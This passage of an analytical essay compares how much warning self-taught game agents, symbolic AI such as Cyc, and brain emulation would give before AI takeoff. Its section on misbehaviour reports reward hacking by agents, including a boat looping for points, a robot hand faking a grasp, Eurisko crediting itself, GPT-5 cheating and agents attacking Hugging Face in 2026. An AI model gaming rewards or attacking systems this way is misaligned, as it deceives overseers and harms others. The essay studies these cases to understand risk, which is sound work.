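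In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt reads the training curve as rising from about 2,400 Elo at hour 15 to about 4,000 at hour 40. A rating of 2,400 is roughly that of the thousandth-best human player, and 4,000 is somewhat better than the best.

The upper figure agrees with other evidence. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, after 36 hours. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives a rating of about 3,700 for Ke Jie, the best human player at the time. A 300-point lead over him would mean winning about 85% of games. The figure for hour 15 comes from Greenblatt's reading of the chart, because DeepMind's text gives no rating for that hour. The link to human ratings is also weak, because DeepMind used only two matches against people, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, to connect its scale to human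 play.

### From hours to years

How long training takes depends on how many computers a developer has. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours. It overtook the leading shogi program in less than two hours and AlphaGo Lee in eight. But DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

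Compute is a better measure, and the total used rose only about 2.7-fold between hours 15 and 40. Greenblatt warns that a single run makes the gap look too small. One reason is that developers usually cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) late in training, on a schedule chosen in advance, and this can raise performance. The effect probably matters little here, because AlphaGo Zero's first cut came after 400,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or at about hour 41 if the steps were evenly spaced. Network size matters more. DeepMind chose a network suited to superhuman play, and a smaller one could probably have reached 2,400 with less compute, which would make the true gap between the two levels larger than 2.7-fold.

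Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute, if systems are properly adapted to each level of compute. The estimate measures skill in standard deviations, which describe how widely players' abilities are spread. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program would be about 7.5 above it, or 3 above the best human. The gap between them is therefore about 5.5 standard deviations. Greenblatt guesses from the Go curve that each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to 4 standard deviations, so closing the gap would take 1.4 to 2.8 tenfold increases.

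DeepMind's longer run gives a rough check. It used a network twice as deep, generated 29 million games, and took about 12 times as much compute as the three-day run. The rating rose from above 4,000 to 5,185, a gain of at most about 1,200 points, or 1,100 for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from 2,400 to 4,000 would take about 30 times as much compute, which is at the low end of Greenblatt's range. The slope in Jones's Hex experiments, 500 points per tenfold increase, would imply a factor of about 1,600. Nobody knows which slope applies to Go in the human range, since Greenblatt found no published series of Go agents each trained with the best settings for its budget.

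The table below converts these figures into years using the rule linking gap to time. The first column of times uses the fifteenfold yearly growth from the earlier illustration, which Greenblatt also assumes for current AI. The second uses Davidson's slower pace.

| Gap in effective compute | At 15-fold growth a year | At tenfold growth every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (the single run) | 4 months | 10 months |
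| 30-fold | 15 months | 3 years |
| 300-fold | 2.1 years | 5 years |

Algorithms may improve faster while a method is new. OpenAI estimates that AlphaZero needed one-eighth of the compute to reach the level AlphaGo Zero had reached a year earlier. If efficiency grew eightfold and compute fivefold each year, crossing the 30- to 300-fold gap would take 11 to 19 months. The rule also assumes that developers must wait for more compute. A developer that already had enough could cross the whole range in one run, as DeepMind did.

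For language models, Greenblatt estimates a gain of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase, partly by comparing the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Crossing 5.5 standard deviations would then take a 300,000-fold increase, or nearly five years at fifteenfold growth a year. Agents trained from scratch would therefore cross that range two to four times faster, as one would expect from Byrnes's argument about imitation.

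But search could explain the difference just as well. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network played at 3,055 Elo, about 2,100 points below the full program. Greenblatt thinks the Go estimate might also fall to about one standard deviation if the program couldn't search while playing, which would remove the apparent advantage of learning from scratch. An agent learning to run a company wouldn't have an exact simulator to search through and couldn't play 4.9 million practice rounds in three days, so it would probably have crossed the human range more slowly than AlphaGo Zero.

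### The agents laboratories built

Between about 2013 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI pursued something close to an agent-first route to general AI. DeepMind began with Atari games, giving its agents only the screen and the score. By 2015, one network design, trained separately on each of 49 games, had come close to or exceeded a professional tester's score on more than half of them. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward comes after a long series of correct moves.

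OpenAI tried to move agents closer to ordinary work with Universe, a platform released in December 2016 that let them operate games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. Agents made little progress with it, and OpenAI later dropped it and returned to collections of games.

The laboratories next targeted more complex games, and their progress was public. In August 2017 an OpenAI agent beat a leading professional at one-on-one Dota 2. A team of five agents lost to professional teams a year later and beat the world champions in April 2019. In StarCraft, another strategy game, programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). DeepMind's AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019, first learned by copying human games.

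Developers had good reason to start with imitation because it gave them a competent system sooner. DeepMind dropped imitation from its Go systems only after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. If developers had focused on agents first, other fields would probably have followed the same pattern, with partly imitative systems performing within the human range before a purely self-taught system surpassed it. Agents could have passed human level with no notice at all only if developers had gone without imitation for years.

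Economic signs would still have been scarce. Silver and colleagues mention robotics, industrial control and online recommendations as areas where methods like theirs had worked, but nobody built a general product that millions of people would pay for. Spending was a better sign than revenue. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero, the largest AI experiment up to that time, cost roughly $10 million, and that the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. An outsider could have inferred from this that laboratories expected something from the work, but not what the agents would be able to do.

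Later results fit the same pattern. In 2025 researchers published Dreamer, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Collecting diamonds takes many steps, and the researchers rewarded Dreamer for reaching each of twelve milestones along the way, so its progress was easy to follow. A successor that year learned from recorded human play, and DeepMind built SIMA 2, an agent for many simulated worlds, on its Gemini language model. More than a decade after the first Atari results, agents that learned from scratch, such as the ones Zheng's team trained on Craftax in 2026, were still mostly playing games. Most of the money had gone to language models by then, so this shows only that the approach was slow with the resources it got.

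### Misbehaviour before usefulness

These agents began exploiting their rewards while they were still weak. In 2016 OpenAI trained one to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there without finishing the race, repeatedly catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

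A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand using people's judgements of short videos. People were supposed to reward the hand for grasping an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, published in 2019, agents exploited flaws in the simulated physics to ride on top of boxes and get over walls.

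A system that mostly copies people is less likely to do such things, because few people would try to win a race by driving in circles. Language models began exploiting their rewards on a large scale after developers added more reinforcement learning, when the models were already useful and widely deployed. METR's report on GPT-5's cheating came out in 2025, less than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If agents trained from scratch had come first, researchers would have seen the same kind of behaviour years earlier, in systems that could do no harm outside a game.

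Early examples of reward exploitation would have partly made up for the missing signs of capability. Developers would have had longer to work on rewards that are harder to exploit, and the robot-hand experiment helped establish the method of training from human judgements that companies later used for chatbots. But reward exploitation shows how an agent may misbehave without showing when it will be able to do serious damage. The CoastRunners result was public for almost a decade before the Hugging Face attack, and no laboratory paused training because of it.

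Investigators would also have had less evidence when something went wrong. After the July 2026 attack, they could read the agents' messages and written reasoning. An agent trained from scratch wouldn't have learned English unless its training environment required it, so investigators would have had to work out its purpose from its actions and the numbers inside its network.

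## Would symbolic AI have grown step by step or in a late surge?

Symbolic AI grew step by step for as long as anyone measured it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat planned for a late surge in its most ambitious project, Cyc, which he started in 1984. People would write down common sense by hand until the system could learn the rest by reading. Lenat forecast several times when this would happen, but it never did. A larger Cyc might still have reached that point, so the evidence for gradual growth is good up to the size Cyc attained and weak beyond it.

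### Rules and inference

Suppose a system contains two facts, that Anna is a surgeon and that Anna is eating lunch, along with these rules:

1. Every surgeon is a doctor.
2. Every doctor is a person.
3. A person who is eating is awake.

When somebody asks whether Anna is awake, the program looks for a rule that ends in "is awake" and finds rule 3, which requires that Anna is a person and that she is eating. The program already has the fact that she is eating. To show that she is a person, it uses rule 2, which requires her to be a doctor, and then rule 1, which requires her to be a surgeon. That fact is also stored, so the program answers yes, even though nobody entered the fact that Anna is awake. Programmers call this method backward chaining.

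Each new rule can combine with all the old ones, so a half-finished system already answers some questions, but it makes strange mistakes where a rule is missing. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) imagine a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

Steady growth in rules doesn't guarantee steady growth in performance. Lenat and Feigenbaum show this with Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules. As its builders added chemical knowledge, the number of possible structures for one compound fell like this:

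| Knowledge added | Structures still possible |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The first four stages would have produced nothing usable for a chemist who needed one answer. Lenat and Feigenbaum also estimated that, for many narrow jobs, a program needs 50 to 1,000 rules to be competent and as many again to get much of the way to expert level. If the number of people writing rules stayed constant, the second set would take about as long to write as the first.

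### Facts entered by hand

Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that about 100 person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten assertions (facts and rules). Liu reports in *Cyc* that the total reached 30 million after 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Output averaged 10,000 assertions per person-year at first and 15,000 over the whole project. Labour grew twentyfold while average output per person-year rose by half, so most of the thirtyfold growth in assertions came from more labour.

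*When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) says that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter, because the basic concepts it relied on were already there. Two years earlier, Lenat and Feigenbaum had been less sure. A bigger collection offers more entries to copy and edit, but it also takes longer to search for related ones, and they thought only trying would show which effect was stronger. On Cyc's figures, copying and editing saved slightly more work than the longer searches added, a smaller gain than Lenat had hoped for. The comparison is rough because later assertions included more specialised business knowledge, which may be easier to write down than common sense.

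Growth of this kind can still be fast if somebody pays for it. In 2001 Lenat thought 100 million assertions would match what a typical person knows. Getting there from 30 million would have taken about 4,700 person-years at Cyc's average pace. A government could have done it in a year by hiring 5,000 people, for roughly half a billion dollars. But training thousands of new staff would have taken time, they would have contradicted one another, and the hiring would have been hard to hide.

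### Why Lenat expected a surge

Lenat's forecast came from two earlier programs that had stopped producing new ideas. AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, then drifted into trivial arithmetic and stopped.

Eurisko, its successor, could also invent and change its own heuristics. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the space game Traveller. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko won again the next year. Lenat had checked the program's work every morning and deleted bad heuristics, and he credited the first victory 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

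One of Eurisko's heuristics also exploited the scoring system, rising almost to the maximum score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat could catch this by reading the rule, which is much easier than working out a neural network's aims from its weights. It would have been harder to catch in a system with 30 million rules.

Eurisko eventually stalled too. Lenat concluded that both programs had started with too little knowledge. People get new ideas partly by drawing analogies with unrelated things they know, and these programs had few to draw on.

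Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched three curves for how fast a system could gain knowledge. The rate of hand entry stays roughly constant. Learning by reading starts slowly and speeds up, because a system that contains more knowledge can interpret more of what it reads. Learning by discovery also speeds up, but it is slower than reading until the system reaches the limit of what humanity knows and has nothing left to read.

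An outsider could easily miss the start of such a surge. Suppose staff add a million assertions a year, and the system also adds 10% of its existing total each year by reading. After five years it has 6.1 million assertions, compared with 5 million from staff alone. During the eighth year, reading begins to add assertions faster than staff do. After thirty years the total is 164 million instead of 30 million. Anyone who knew what share of new entries came from reading would have had years of warning. But if reading didn't work at all below some threshold, that share would have stayed at zero until the surge began.

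### The crossover that kept moving

In 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected that number to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again by the end of 1994, when it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own. He jokingly gave 1 September 1994 as the date when machines would learn.

By 1995 Cyc's total was about a million, not 50 million. Lenat wrote that Cyc was moving toward the transition and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from volunteers on the internet, and would know everything humanity knew by about 2011. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the system was ready for use after 31 years. The uses were commercial, such as helping a hospital find patients for clinical studies. As of 2025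 there was no public evidence that Cyc was learning mostly by itself.

The estimate of how much knowledge would be enough changed along with the predicted date. In 1987 it was under a million "frames", each holding several facts about one concept. The 1989 forecast implied about 50 million entries, and by 1991 the figure was 10 million facts. An observer who took these forecasts seriously would have had repeated false alarms and would not have known which threshold to watch.

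Cyc may have stopped before it had enough knowledge, or reading may require something that more assertions can't provide. Language models later learned from ordinary text without a handwritten store of common sense, so such a store wasn't necessary, though a large enough one might still have worked.

### Faster reasoning

A symbolic system can also improve because its reasoning engine gets faster. The best measurements of this come from solvers, which are programs for tightly defined problems. A SAT solver takes a set of statements built from yes-or-no variables and looks for values that make them all true. It can also do inference. For example, to check whether Anna is awake, a user can add "Anna is not awake" to the facts and rules. If the solver proves that they can't all be true together, she must be awake.

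*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers. The researchers gave each solver 200 problems and up to 15 minutes for each. The table gives the lowest and highest number of problems solved by the three solvers in each group.

| | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 37–73 | 77–106 |
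| Computer from 2019 | 71–93 | 188–195 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. Neither solved much more than half the problems, while new software on the new machine solved nearly all of them. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems and solvers might give different results. Their test also largely misses an earlier jump, because two of the three old solvers came after it. In the late 1990s, solvers began working out which choices had led to a contradiction and recording a new rule against that combination.

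Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) instead measured how fast solvers run, in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They looked at linear programming, which finds the best plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints, and the mixed-integer version, where some quantities must be whole numbers.

| | Better hardware | Better algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | about 20× | about 9× | about 180× |
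| Mixed-integer | about 20× | about 50× | about 1,000× |

A fiftyfold gain over twenty years averages about 22% a year, and the thousandfold total averages about 41%. These averages leave out the problems the old solvers couldn't finish, including 149 from a standard collection that they couldn't solve even with 24 hours for each. For a single problem, Koch and colleagues describe a jump followed by steady progress. The jump from unsolvable to solved almost always comes from a better algorithm, and faster machines then help shorten the solving time. One huge linear program was unsolved in 2008, took 139 days in 2009 and later took 16.5 hours.

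Other estimates vary enormously. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up in mixed-integer solvers from 1991 to 2015 from better methods alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a speed-up of a thousandfold to a millionfold since the early 2000s, including hardware gains, and credits decades of small improvements rather than any single technique. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) discusses another benchmark that shows long, steady solver progress, and points out that the trend looks smooth partly because it averages problems of different difficulty. The paper also notes that the head of a solver company ran the benchmark and had a reason to show large gains.

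Even a thousandfold speed-up might not help a general reasoner much. If ten rules could apply at every step, the speed-up would let a full search go only three steps further. Adding knowledge makes this worse because more rules can apply at each step. If the number doubled to twenty, searching six steps ahead would take 64 times as much work. Cyc's developers gave up on finding every conclusion that followed from its assertions and wrote specialised reasoning modules instead, eventually more than a thousand. SAT and mixed-integer solvers also work in much simpler languages than Cyc's, so their gains don't carry over directly.

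### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI might arrive, and both used Lenat's work as evidence. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had then wasted years on Cyc. He thought Eurisko stalled because it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a huge space of possibilities. Adding more entries to Cyc's database wouldn't help, in his view, because a word in a database lacks the mental machinery that gives the word meaning in a person's head.

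Hanson replied that anyone so impressed by Eurisko should take seriously the lesson that Lenat, its builder, drew from it. Lenat thought that architecture, or a system's basic design, was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little.

No single project is likely to leap far ahead if intelligence is mostly accumulated content, because many groups can build up that content and trade it. But if a few insights into architecture matter most, the team that finds the last one might leap far ahead. Yudkowsky later debated a related point with Christiano.

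Eurisko's stall doesn't show whether knowledge or design matters more, because it had little knowledge and a crude design, and either could have been the cause. Cyc is a better test of Hanson's emphasis on knowledge, since its developers added knowledge on a large scale and no surge followed, though Lenat could always argue that Cyc needed more.

Hanson also predicted that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, and programs able to use Cyc would come well before programs able to use ordinary human writing. Few projects imported it, and language models learned from ordinary writing. That counts against Hanson's view of how machines would get their content, but less against the claim that they need a lot of it, since Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Yudkowsky can point to the new designs that made such learning possible. Neither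 of them had described a system that gets most of its content by predicting text.

### What an outsider could have counted

Solver progress was easy to follow because researchers have held SAT competitions for decades and Hans Mittelmann has run public benchmarks. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* describes how newcomers from Chinese companies quickly rose to the top of those benchmarks. The number of people working on a handwritten system would have been a fair guide to how fast it was growing.

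Lenat called the precise number of facts in Cyc a red herring, though it is the obvious thing to count. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. It had one general rule, that two occupations are unrelated unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand assertions such as "surgeons are doctors". Without the general rule, staff would have needed another million assertions such as "surgeons are rarely masons", which would have doubled Cyc's total without letting it answer any new questions.

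Cyc's total also stayed at about a million between 1990 and 1995 while staff re-entered its contents in a more expressive language, so the count did not reflect that improvement. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus as saying that industry now commonly uses collections of a billion facts, but Cyc can still express a wider range of human thoughts.

Outsiders could have judged Cyc's progress much better from its scores on questions its staff had never seen and from the share of new knowledge it acquired without their help. But Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, and its company took most of the documentation offline around 2015, so outsiders had only the fact count and Lenat's forecasts to go on.

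## How much warning would brain emulation give?

Brain emulation would probably give years of warning that it was coming, because researchers would need to get it working in small animals before they could expect it to work in people. Gradually rising ability would give much less warning, because an emulated mouse couldn't do office work and the first accurate emulation of a person would start at roughly human level. How quickly things changed after that would depend largely on which of three things came last: fast enough computers, a scan of a human brain, or the knowledge of how to turn the scan into a working model.

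### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it behaves like a brain for the same internal reasons. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model might write like the diarist, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory in the copied brain or report that it had none.

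Researchers first record the activity of a living animal's neurons, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active. After the animal dies, they preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to about twenty times its size, so that researchers can see synapses, the connections between neurons, with an ordinary light microscope.

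Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or merging two into one. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

A connectome doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how the connections change as the animal learns, so researchers write equations for each kind of cell and adjust the constants until the model reproduces the activity they recorded. Finally, they run the model in a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

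Interviewed by Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson argued that to emulate a brain, engineers need to know only how each type of cell processes signals, not why the brain works at higher levels. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, objects that one computer can emulate another only because people designed computers, and nobody designed the brain. If Lee is right, there may be no level below which engineers can safely leave out detail.

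### Missing gears

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives brain emulation as a likely example of a technology that may not work at all if a few pieces are missing. A project that was 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the ability. This is conjecture, but work on the worm *C. elegans* offers some support. The worm has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says that a single chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. The most advanced model can crawl but can't learn, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post.

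A human-sized model shows the same problem. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Judging progress by neuron count alone would have led to the false conclusion that human brain emulation had arrived.

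The effect of a gap in an emulation depends on what is missing. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so an emulation might work without some of its neurons. The 2026 post suggests that an emulation without the rules by which connections between neurons change might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but form no new memories. If the rules were slightly wrong, it might resemble the original person after long-term drug use, with altered learning, emotions and personality.

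Such emulations would be nearly worthless to an employer, but few people would ignore a precursor that talked like a particular person for a minute and then became incoherent. The missing-gears argument is therefore more convincing about when emulation would make money than about when outsiders would notice it.

### Worm, fly and mouse

The table shows how far each part of the work had come by 2025 or 2026. The figures are from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, who led their project.

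| | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | about half | whole, about ten times | basic movement |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | tens of thousands | whole, more than once | feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | tiny areas, in patients | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | all neurons, with guessed wiring |

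The fly model is only a partial emulation. When researchers fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

Recording brain activity is furthest behind. The best recordings of mice capture about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a complete recording would need 14 billion readings a second for a mouse, 700 times more, and 17.2 trillion for a human, 860,000 times more. Recording capacity grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. At that pace, researchers would need about 24 more years to record a whole mouse brain and about 50 to record a human one, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to hinder this growth. They want researchers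 to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where both can be measured, and then apply what they learn to brains too large to record.

Mapping has become cheaper much faster than experts expected. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole project would take about five years and cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars, partly because new software cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at that price, but if Schons is right, the 2023 cost estimate was out of date by more than a factor of 20 within three years.

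In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported that scientists expect full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. If the small-animal emulations succeed, Schons's optimistic guess is a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a first human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. These dates would leave a decade or more between a working fly emulation and a working human one.

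Emulating animals would show that the method worked, but not how useful it could be to employers, because an accurate emulation of a mouse is only as clever as a mouse. A series of animal emulations could therefore give long warning of a human emulation while producing few of the economic signs that came with language models.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when emulation might arrive and which part would hold it up. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, generated 100,000 possible futures from these inputs:

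- The level of detail an emulation needs, centred on a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour.
- A budget for computers of $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
- Future computing power per dollar, from S-shaped curves fitted to past data, so that growth eventually levels off.
- A date within 30 years when serious work on scanning begins, followed by about ten years of work, give or take ten.
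- A much wider spread of times, with a standard deviation of 30 years, for learning how to turn a scan into a model.

In each future, emulation arrives when computers, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Among the futures where it arrives, it does so by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. It arrives before 2040 in only 2.4%. In 20% of the futures, computers never become good enough.

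Different assumptions about computing power change the results considerably:

| Computing data | Median date | Computers last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-shaped growth | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Older data, S-shaped growth | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | most cases | few | few |

The exponential version gives later dates because it follows the slower long-run trend in computing, not the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg admits that the model is largely a combination of his own guesses. It is more useful for showing how the order of arrival affects takeoff than for predicting that order.

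### If computers come last

In this scenario, researchers can already emulate small animals but can't afford a computer big enough to emulate a person. Schons estimates that, with the simplest model neurons, emulating a mouse takes about 20 GPUs and emulating a human about 20,000. If the price of computing halves every two years, a project that could just afford a mouse emulation would have to wait ten halvings, or 20 years, to afford a human one on the same budget. During that time, anyone could see that the method worked and estimate when a human emulation would become affordable.

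The first emulations would also be few and expensive. In this case, the model puts the price of each at between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg considers $1 million roughly the price at which an emulation could compete with a human worker. If the first emulations cost $1 billion each, falling computing costs would again take 20 years to bring the price down to $1 million.

A project could run the emulation slowly, which might give an even earlier sign. At a hundredth of normal speed, the emulation would need only a hundredth of the processing power, which the same budget could buy about 13 years sooner. It would still need as much memory, because the computer must store the state of every synapse.

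Computing power now looks less likely than it did in 2014 to be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. Schons says the main difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters, not running the model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a more detailed emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million by the end of 2026. Computing power could still be the obstacle if an emulation had to track individual proteins.

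### If scanning comes last

The same post estimates how many microscopes it would take to scan a human brain in a year. In the most advanced demonstration of expansion microscopy it cites, one microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of tissue in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year if it ran nonstop. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one in a year would take roughly 900,000 microscopes. Another microscope design collects images 56 times as fast, which would reduce that to about 16,000.

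Processing the tissue would take 1,000 to 2,000 staff. Including the people who build the microscopes, the total would peak at 1,500 to 4,000, about as many as work in one large factory. The microscope parts would cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

These numbers are shaky. The faster microscopes don't yet have the resolution to trace every neuron, so the estimate assumes that engineers can combine speed with resolution. The author takes credit for the ideas but used Claude extensively for the calculations, and Claude wrote most of the supporting appendices. The post estimates a total cost of about $4 billion, whereas Schons extrapolates from the mouse to about $100 billion for a first human connectome.

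Even the cheaper version would be hard to hide from the industry. Nobody has 16,000 suitable microscopes, so makers of lasers, cameras and precision stages would receive enormous orders. The images would fill about a billion one-terabyte drives, or 8 million with the best compression reported so far. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on brain emulation, and the project would need several times as many. Suppliers, competitors and intelligence agencies could notice even if the project announced nothing.

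A slower project would be less conspicuous. Over ten years, the same scan would need about 1,600 microscopes and 100 to 200 people to process tissue, compared with about 64,000 microscopes to finish in three months. A mouse brain is 2,400 times smaller than a human one, so a laboratory could scan it in a year with seven microscopes, too few to attract attention.

Outsiders could infer from the build-up that somebody expected to use a human scan, but not whether the model would work. If it did work, takeoff could be quick, because the computers and neuroscience would already be in place. Sandberg points out that the project might make many copies from only a few scanned brains, so thousands of workers could start with the same skills and faults.

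### If neuroscience comes last

Brain emulation would give the least warning if scans and computers were ready but the models didn't work because nobody knew some rule about how neurons behave. Sandberg warns that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, after so long without progress that people had stopped watching the field. Emulation of the worm C. elegans has been in roughly this position since 1986, with a complete wiring map and plenty of computing power.

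Many emulations could then start at once because cheap computers would already exist, a situation called hardware overhang. If $1 million bought 1,000 emulations, a project with $1 billion could run a million from the beginning. The model also produces more extreme cases, with billions of emulations per million dollars, but Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take them. Every year without the breakthrough makes computing cheaper and the eventual jump larger.

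However, this could happen without notice only if somebody had scanned a human brain before knowing how to use the scan. It would be strange to spend billions on such a scan. The 2026 post warns that a team might discover too late that it had failed to record some important molecule, and it couldn't rescan the brain because scanning destroys it. If nobody had a usable scan when the breakthrough came, the project would still have to build its microscopes, and outsiders would get about as much notice as if scanning had come last.

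The chance of a sudden arrival is probably lower than the 35% of the model's futures in which neuroscience comes last. The model draws the scanning and neuroscience delays separately once it has picked a starting date, though Sandberg suggests that progress in one would probably speed up the other. A neuroscience breakthrough would also work on worms and flies, and a gaming computer can already run a fly-sized model. A team that published its animal results would alert everyone at that point, but a secretive team with a good human scan could go straight to emulating a human.

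Researchers might also use partial knowledge of the brain to build AI without copying any particular brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers this much easier than emulation. The series of animal emulations would then have given warning of a human emulation, but a different kind of AI would have arrived instead.

### An economy of copied minds

Bostrom expected takeoff to be slower if emulation came before other kinds of advanced AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book. Emulations might use computers inefficiently, leaving less hardware overhang. They would also be faster and more numerous than people, but not qualitatively much cleverer. A second transition, from emulations to AI, might follow. Bostrom thought it would be less explosive because the emulations would already be fast and numerous.

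This fits better with a world where computing power is the last requirement for brain emulation to be met than with one where neuroscience is. A million emulated researchers could greatly speed up science even if none were smarter than the person scanned.

Hanson pictures an economy in which a new worker costs about as much as a new computer, and growth rises dramatically. In Hanson (2008), *Emulations Go Foom*, the change begins when a project starts selling emulations because they cost much less than the wages of some profession. The project would find the revenue hard to resist, but regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product. This process would be a public warning sign, with visible prices, customers and complaints.

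Current costs are far above that point. Renting 20,000 H100s at an illustrative $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, or 200 times the pay of a professional who earns $200 an hour. If computing prices halved every two years, closing the gap would take about 15 years. But Hanson also expected engineers to easily find several orders of magnitude of savings at first, by cutting corners and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Savings that large could close the gap very soon after the first success, so takeoff might not be slow even if computers were the last obstacle.

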